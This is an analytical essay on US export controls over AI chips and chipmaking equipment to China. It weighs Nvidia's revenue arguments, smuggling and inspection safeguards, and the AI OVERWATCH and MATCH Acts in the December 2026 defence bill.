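Beijing's response to the relaxed US controls is more revealing. The week Trump offered H200s in December 2025, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion of incentives for its chip industry. Beijing must have begun planning these before the offer, so the timing alone proves little. Still, if American sales reduced China's determination to make its own chips, one would expect some sign of it by now. Instead, Beijing has spent most of a year restricting imports that Washington approved.

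More effort doesn't necessarily produce more good chips, either. CFR found that Huawei was falling further behind, with American chips going from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its current best. The equipment controls are probably a large part of the reason.

Huang thinks people overstate the importance of manufacturing. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times better than Hopper, though the transistors had improved by only about 75%. By the official measure, the B200 is a little more than twice as powerful as the H200, so most of the gain he claims must come from memory, links between chips, software and new number formats. Even if 50 times is too high, his point is a good one, because Huawei can improve those too.

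The controls have probably made Chinese companies more eager to buy Chinese chips, though Beijing would have paid for much of China's chip industry anyway. Lifting the controls on chips wouldn't necessarily make those companies less eager. Huawei appears to be selling nearly all the AI chips it can make, and memory and manufacturing are the main limits on its output. If ByteDance bought another 100,000 H200s, Huawei could sell somebody else the chips ByteDance no longer wanted, and China would have the H200s as well as the Huawei chips.

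This could change in a few years if Huawei has more chips than customers. American sales would then take business from it, and Sacks's plan would make more sense. The Semiconductor Industry Association sensibly proposed that any policy include a verifiable assessment of whether enough foreign products of comparable quality are available. Huawei doesn't pass that test because its output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

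Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more cautiously that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is almost certainly true. But a control can be worth having if it slows China down, and the safeguards wouldn't stop China either.

### Does Nvidia need the money?

ITIF (2025) argued in May that American chip companies need world markets to pay for expensive research, because the American market alone is too small. It pointed to the $5.5 billion that Nvidia said it would lose from the new restrictions on the H20.

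That is a lot of money, but Nvidia now takes in more than that every five days. According to Nvidia's results for the quarter ending 25 October 2026:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion |
| All operating expenses, including research | $9.2 billion |
| Operating income | $77.5 billion |
| Dividends and share purchases | $28.1 billion |

Licensed data centre sales to China were $2.4 billion of this:

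$2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion = 2.1%

At Nvidia's average gross margin of 74.8%, those sales would have brought in about $1.8 billion in gross profit before the government's 25% share. Without them, Nvidia would still have had more than $75 billion left after paying for all its research. It gave its shareholders three times as much as it spent on research, sales and administration combined.

The $2.4 billion reflects a nearly closed market. Huang once put China's value to Nvidia at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. The gross profit on that would be about $9.4 billion, enough to cover all of Nvidia's operating expenses. But Nvidia already covers those expenses several times over, so lack of money isn't what limits its research.

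Nvidia doesn't seem to be counting on the Chinese market, either. In March 2026 Huang said the company was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers (caption in Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). By November it had stopped shipping those chips. It forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter, assuming no data centre computing sales to China, and had increased its supplier commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

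Chinese demand also reaches Nvidia in other ways. Chips that a Malaysian company buys to rent to ByteDance wouldn't count as licensed sales to China, and the graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered had a total list price of over $35 billion. So further controls could cost Nvidia far more than $2.4 billion a quarter, though it could sell some of those chips to other customers.

The revenue claim is stronger for companies without Nvidia's profits. A firm that makes chipmaking tools or ordinary chips might get much of its income from China and have no American buyers waiting to replace its Chinese customers. ITIF's economic model (2025) estimates the effects on research and jobs if controls cut the American chip industry off from China completely. That is a reason to be careful about broad restrictions on ordinary chips, but a licence requirement for AI data centres would be a much smaller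 change.

### Polish buyers and Gulf campuses

The industry's best evidence concerns the burden on allies. The AI Diffusion Rule put many NATO members, including Poland and Czechia, in its middle tier, where countries were subject to quotas. India and Luxembourg had the same basic quota, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that one large cloud company could have used up a country's whole quota and left nothing for its rivals.

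The association said that a chip's TPP could count against a quota several times as unfinished parts moved between factories. A country that packaged chips for export could have run out of quota without installing any servers. The association also doubted that BIS had the staff to run the scheme.

These are good objections to that rule, and BIS has since rescinded most of it. They don't apply to every possible control. A buyer in Warsaw still doesn't need a licence for advanced chips if it has no Chinese parent and doesn't rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The five countries that BIS added in November 2026 have a stronger complaint, since their hospitals and banks now have to wait for licences because of what other companies did.

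Sacks was more worried about the Gulf. He said that by restricting sales there, the United States would "push them into the arms of China". But China would have had trouble supplying them. Even at the B200's performance, the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary deal would come to:

500,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 1.1 million H100-equivalents

That is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Chinese companies also want Huawei's chips. The UAE could still turn to China for smaller projects or for political support. But it will need American chips for the largest data centres for some years, so the United States can ask for strict terms without much risk of losing the customer.

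### Buyers with something to lose

The argument is strongest when the buyer is trustworthy and the site is open to inspection. Suppose Microsoft wants to install 10,000 H200s near Warsaw. It would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by selling the servers, and Poland would probably let American officials in to count the chips, which would take a day or two. Refusing the sale would barely change how much compute China ends up with, but Polish customers would lose a data centre. Safeguards are clearly enough to deal with smuggling in this case.

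Counting the chips doesn't show who rents them, so Microsoft would also have to tell BIS about its large Chinese tenants and get permission to rent to them. A stricter control would then seem to add little.

The case is weaker if the details change. If a new cloud company owned the site, it might have little to lose beyond the chips. If the local government took months to arrange a visit, the company could move the servers in the meantime. And if the buyer were Tencent, even perfect inspections would only confirm that a leading Chinese developer had the chips.

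A good reputation isn't enough to put a buyer in the trusted group, either. Megaspeed described itself as an Nvidia partner, and Aperia actually was one. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse Aperia's chief executive of conspiring to defraud server suppliers by lying about who would use the servers. BIS would do better to consider what a company stands to lose, who can inspect its chips and how soon inspectors can reach them.

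## The case for wider controls

The main argument for wider controls is that safeguards govern where a chip is and how its owner uses it, but even a lawful sale adds to a rival's computing power. If American officials visited Tencent every week and found each licensed H200 in its rack running a harmless program, China would still have more computing power than before the sale. Supporters also argue that nobody can take back a delivered chip, that safeguards depend on people who may not cooperate, and that a plain ban is easier to enforce than a list of conditions.

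### Compute that arrives lawfully

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the argument about total compute in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which estimated how far the American advantage in newly made AI chips would shrink at different levels of H200 sales. The same year, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed holding China's total AI computing power to about 10% of America's.

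China was probably above that target already. At the end of 2025 it had about 2 million H100-equivalents to America's 14.4 million, or 14%. Suppose all 879,868 chips that BIS approved were H200s and reached Chinese data centres:

14.4 million ÷ (2 million + 0.88 million) = 5

On those figures, the American advantage over China in AI compute would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1, even if every buyer kept all its promises to BIS. With world AI compute growing 3.3-fold a year, that is equivalent to cutting China's lag from 20 months to 16.

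The effect on China's best models would probably be smaller. They are only about seven months behind, so if the same proportion held, the extra chips would be worth about six weeks. The extra chips would more directly affect how much AI China can use, because 44% more chips can serve roughly 44% more customers or AI agents.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require BIS to certify before approving a sale that the sale would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". This test of total compute would cover a gap in the January 2026 rule, which caps each chip model separately. But a licence for 10,000 H200s would cover chips equal to only 0.07% of the American stock, and an official could easily certify such a small sale as harmless. Eighty-eight such licences would add up to everything BIS approved. The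 test would work only if BIS counted each sale together with the earlier ones.

Anthropic has also argued for protecting the American lead in compute. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), it supported the AI Diffusion Rule and asked for a lower limit on what buyers in middle-tier countries could import without a licence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such controls because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Its views on which risks justify a ban therefore deserve as much caution as Nvidia's views on which sales are safe, though the calculation above doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures.

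### No recall

If BIS refuses a sale and later decides it would have been harmless, it can approve the sale then, and Nvidia will have lost some revenue. But if BIS approves a sale and later regrets it, it can quickly suspend the licence to stop further deliveries but has no way to disable the chips already in China. Getting them back may also be difficult. Russia kept most of the IBM computers at Arzamas-16 for years despite American protests. The buyer would also still have any models it had trained in the meantime, even after the chips stopped working.

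This is a good reason to wait when officials are unsure, but it gets weaker with time because a batch of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's compute. If world compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, the batch will have 30% of its original share after one year and 9% after two. A mistaken sale therefore does most of its damage early, which won't reassure people who expect the next two years to matter most.

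Nvidia could reply that lost customers are hard to recover too, and some might indeed stay with Huawei after rewriting their software. But the prices Chinese companies were paying for H200 servers in late 2026, after more than a year of interrupted supply, suggest that many would come back.

The senators who drafted the AI OVERWATCH Act seem to have recognised that chip exports can't be undone. Their April text would end every existing licence to sell the chips it covers to Chinese companies. That would stop pending deliveries, but it would come too late for any H200s already in warehouses in Hong Kong, which the bill treats as part of China.

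### Inspectors, hosts and honest answers

CNAS provided much of the evidence that BIS lacks the people to run its safeguards. A shortage of inspectors is only part of the problem. Suppose a safeguard works only if the seller asks the right questions, the buyer answers honestly, the local government admits inspectors, BIS has someone to send, and that person can recognise a violation. If each has a 90% chance of going right:

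0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59

The whole chain would work 59% of the time, but safeguards don't always form a chain. Two independent checks that each catch half of all diverted shipments would together catch three-quarters. A location check and a whistleblower could back each other up in this way, but a customer list and an inspection based on that list could both fail because of the same lie.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow the process can be. By 9 December 2026, about a year and a half after BIS inspected the company, a federal indictment had alleged that it helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

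CNAS recommended more money for BIS and rewards for whistleblowers, which would improve the safeguards rather than replace them. That is a reasonable approach in Malaysia or Poland, where more inspectors could do more inspections. In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides when American officials can visit, and a bigger BIS budget wouldn't change that. The argument for wider controls therefore supports a ban on sales to China much better than restrictions on friendly countries.

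### Licensed chips as cover

If nobody may sell H200s to China, an informant's photograph of a rack of them in a Shanghai data centre is good evidence of a violation. But if BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for sale there, an investigator first has to get the serial numbers to find out whether these ones are legal. Legal sales also give smugglers legitimate paperwork to copy.

The Select Committee applied similar reasoning to chipmaking machines in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025). It reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024 and called for bans covering all of China instead of particular companies. Under a ban on particular companies, a seller has to know which plant will use a machine, which is unnecessary under a countrywide ban. Lawmakers worry that Chinese chipmakers buy machines for older plants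 and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

Even clear rules need enforcement. BIS refused to license Blackwell chips for China throughout 2025, yet Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

A ban could also encourage smuggling by raising prices. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were worth about 80,000 H200s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 averages 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. To replace every licensed chip, smugglers would have to increase their business by two-thirds:

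80,000 ÷ 120,000 = 67%

A ban can increase smuggling and still leave China with fewer chips. Smugglers could probably replace some of the lost supply, but replacing all of it would be difficult because the November 2026 rule now requires licences in several of the countries they used most.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Mast wrote the House version of this bill. In the Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it with cosponsors from both parties, including Warren and Cotton. Under the April text:

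1. Existing licences for covered chips end on the day the bill becomes law.
2. BIS refuses every new application within one business day. This freeze lasts until 14 days after the Commerce Department gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. After the freeze, BIS must still refuse the most powerful chips. To license a weaker one, it must send Congress the application and several certifications, then wait at least 30 days.

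The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so a department that wanted to sell chips could finish it in a few weeks, and a reluctant one could keep the freeze going for years.

| Chip | TPP | First sold | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Before 2026 | Possible, with certifications |
| H200 | 15,832 | Before 2026 | Possible, with certifications |
| A hypothetical new chip for China | 5,000 | After 1 January 2026 | Always refused |
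| B200 | 36,000 | Before 2026 | Always refused |

The lower limit for new chips, 4,800 TPP, would stop Nvidia from designing one product after another to fit just under the American limits. This explains the third row, which looks odd because the new chip has less than a third of the H200's processing performance. The bill leaves a gap, however, by excluding chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Some powerful graphics cards might qualify for this exclusion, and Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million of those.

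The certifications would require BIS to show it can verify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, even indirectly. BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with Chinese laws that require companies to help the security services. It is hard to see how an official could honestly certify this for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as linked to the Chinese military. In practice, the review could come close to a ban.

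Mast's June amendment to the defence bill added a way for Congress to stop a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A coalition letter that FDD Action (2026) announced in June asked Congress to treat chip exports like foreign military sales, which follow much the same process. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by such a resolution. The review would mainly publicise each sale before it happened, when critics could still object. The public learned the details of the 2026 licences only after BIS had approved them.

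Licensing under the bill would be slow and take up BIS staff time, because every sale needs written analyses and the agreement of several departments. BIS would have less time for other applicants, such as Malaysian hospitals, which also need licences now. A freeze would save BIS effort, because refusing an application in one day takes little work. The objection about staff time is therefore stronger against detailed review than against a simple ban.

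The bill became milder during 2026. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the July version affirms President Trump's ban on the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Banks' website. For weaker chips, Banks' summary lists certifications on American supply, end users and remote access, much like the conditions in the January rule. It doesn't mention ending existing licences or freezing new ones.

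An 18-month ban on chips that BIS already refuses to license would change little at first. Its value is that it would bind the president, who reversed himself on both the H20 and the H200. If he signed it on 31 December 2026, he could not offer Blackwells to Xi Jinping in a trade deal until mid-2028.

### GAIN AI and the American queue

Banks had tried a different approach in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate passed it as part of that year's defence bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

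The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for chips. During a shortage, this would have limited sales to China, because American companies would have been waiting for the same chips. Once American demand was met, though, China could have bought as many as Nvidia could make. The bill would therefore have addressed the concern about total compute only while chips were scarce.

### Machines that make chips

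The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. A machine in a Chinese factory keeps adding to China's compute for years, so selling one can matter more than selling a batch of chips.

Consider a hypothetical production line that processes 1,000 silicon wafers a month. A standard wafer has room for about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size Huawei uses. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work:

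1,000 × 50 × 12 = 600,000 working pieces a year

If each AI chip needs two pieces, the line could supply 300,000 chips a year. If those chips performed like the Ascend 950, they would match the combined performance of about 150,000 H200s. China would also need enough memory for them, which is one reason the bill covers memory makers too.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban certain tools throughout China and cut off named chipmakers from other equipment and repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the first list included immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed the blanket ban on the etching tools. The named companies are CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to a summary from Senator Pete Ricketts (2026),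 the bill's lead Senate sponsor.

The ban on repairs partly solves the problem that goods are hard to recall once exported. An H200 can run for years without Nvidia's help, but a lithography machine needs regular maintenance and specialised parts. Withdrawing the engineers could therefore reduce the output of machines that China already owns.

American toolmakers face tighter rules than some of their foreign competitors, so China can buy tools from the Netherlands or Japan that American companies can't sell to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the bill "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking". Moolenaar is one of the bill's original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026).

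Under the bill, American officials would first try to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally didn't, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that ally's exports. It could do this for a Dutch machine that contained almost any American part, or even just a chip made with American tools. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip.

Representative Michael Baumgartner's June amendment, which offered the bill for inclusion in the defence bill, softened several of these terms:

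| Term | Senate text, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on new tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Repairs at restricted plants | Denial | Licence required |

The amendment would also expire after five years. If it became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or late October with the extension. China could keep buying tools in the meantime, so a longer period for diplomacy would let more machines reach Chinese factories. Both versions contain warnings about stockpiling.

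### What it would cost allies

China accounted for about 33% of the Dutch lithography company ASML's revenue in 2025, according to LatestLY's *US lawmakers introduce bipartisan MATCH Act*. ASML wouldn't lose all of that revenue under the bill, because it could still sell China equipment that the ban did not cover. But the Dutch government would face an American law restricting a Dutch company's most important products, and ASML's engineers could no longer service some machines the company had already sold.

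The June text includes two provisions meant to limit the damage. Officials must consider whether China already makes a comparable tool in large numbers. If it does, there is little reason to restrict the tool, since a ban would mostly shift sales to the Chinese supplier. The bill also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects chipmakers such as Samsung.

Resentment could still reduce cooperation elsewhere. The United States needs Dutch customs data and Singaporean police to catch smugglers, and a government that feels bullied may take longer to answer its requests. The April text calls a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives", the best and most sustainable path, but it only asks officials to assess incentives and doesn't provide any.

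Foreign suppliers are a bigger concern for controls on chipmaking tools than for controls on AI chips. No company outside the United States could soon replace Nvidia's sales, but ASML and Japanese toolmakers can supply machines today. Allied agreement is therefore essential to the MATCH Act but much less important to a ban on selling Blackwells.

### Rare earths

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had called the three chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains. China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, because it refines most of the world's supply. These metals go into electric motors, missiles and the precise magnets in chipmaking machines. When the Treasury's rule on data centres came out in November, Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, asked whether Beijing would retaliate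 and noted that rare earths might again "come into view".

This objection is serious because Washington suspended its controls on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025. Beijing has good reason to try the tactic again. A shortage of rare earth magnets would disrupt a factory in Ohio within weeks, while any benefit from slower Chinese chipmaking would take years to appear.

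Supporters of wider controls can answer that Beijing loses leverage each time it restricts metal exports, because buyers pay for new mines and refineries elsewhere. Huang makes almost the same argument about American chip controls and Huawei. Anyone who accepts the argument for chips should probably accept it for metals too, although new refineries take years to build.

The risk of retaliation also depends on the measure. The 18-month ban on Blackwells would put an existing refusal into law, so China would lose little that it has now. The MATCH Act could take away tools and repairs that Chinese factories currently rely on, which would give Beijing far more reason to retaliate. Beijing could also exclude American companies from its market, as it partly did to the memory maker Micron in 2023. That threat matters much less for Nvidia's best chips, since Beijing was already restricting their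 import.

### The defence bill of 8 December

The House's final text of the defence bill includes versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. According to McGuire, cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, the text would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The MATCH provisions are softer than those in the original bill but would still require a ban on using American technology in several important tools that China can now buy.

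The requirement on remote access would go further than the November 2026 rule. BIS could withdraw its own rules, but not a licensing requirement ordered by Congress.

As of 9 December, the bill still needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. The House could vote that week, and the Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to Mills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a former Republican congressman urged lawmakers to leave out measures that would harm the chip industry. The same approach had defeated GAIN AI a year earlier. This time, lawmakers were angry about Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the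 accusation.

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Banks as saying the hearing had "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now". The hearing mainly supported better screening, because a compromised customer relationship is little evidence about whether China should have more H200s or whether a Dutch company should repair machines in Shanghai.

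Banks also cited a survey, saying that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. On the survey's direct question about such sales, 57% supported strict limits and 36% opposed them. A larger share, 64%, put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of American companies' freedom to sell abroad. Neither question mentioned rare earths or the burden on allies.

### A ban needs screening too

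The government would still need to carry out checks under a ban, although some of the arguments for one make them sound unnecessary. Sending the servers in the Super Micro case to China without a licence was already illegal, so a stricter law would have changed nothing unless somebody had discovered where they were going.

Suppose China gets 300,000 chips a year under licence and smugglers bring in another 200,000. Strong screening and tracking would cut the smuggling to 50,000, while a ban would end the licensed sales but increase smuggling by half:

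| | Weak checks | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales | 500,000 chips | 350,000 chips |
| Ban | 300,000 chips | 75,000 chips |

In this example, the ban alone cuts China's supply only a little more than strong checks alone, but together they cut it by 85%. Although the numbers are invented, the pattern will hold whenever both licensed sales and smuggling are large. A ban stops licensed sales, which even perfect checks would allow, and better checks limit how many of the banned chips smugglers can replace.

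The AI OVERWATCH Act itself relies on safeguards. It would let a "trusted United States person", such as a large American cloud company, send chips to most countries without a licence. To qualify, the company would need secure sites, strong customer checks and annual audits or attestations. It would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and investors from China and other countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it.

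The MATCH Act would also need inspections. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so a Korean company could still receive a restricted machine for its Chinese plant. Inspectors would have to check that the machine stayed there and did not end up at SMIC.
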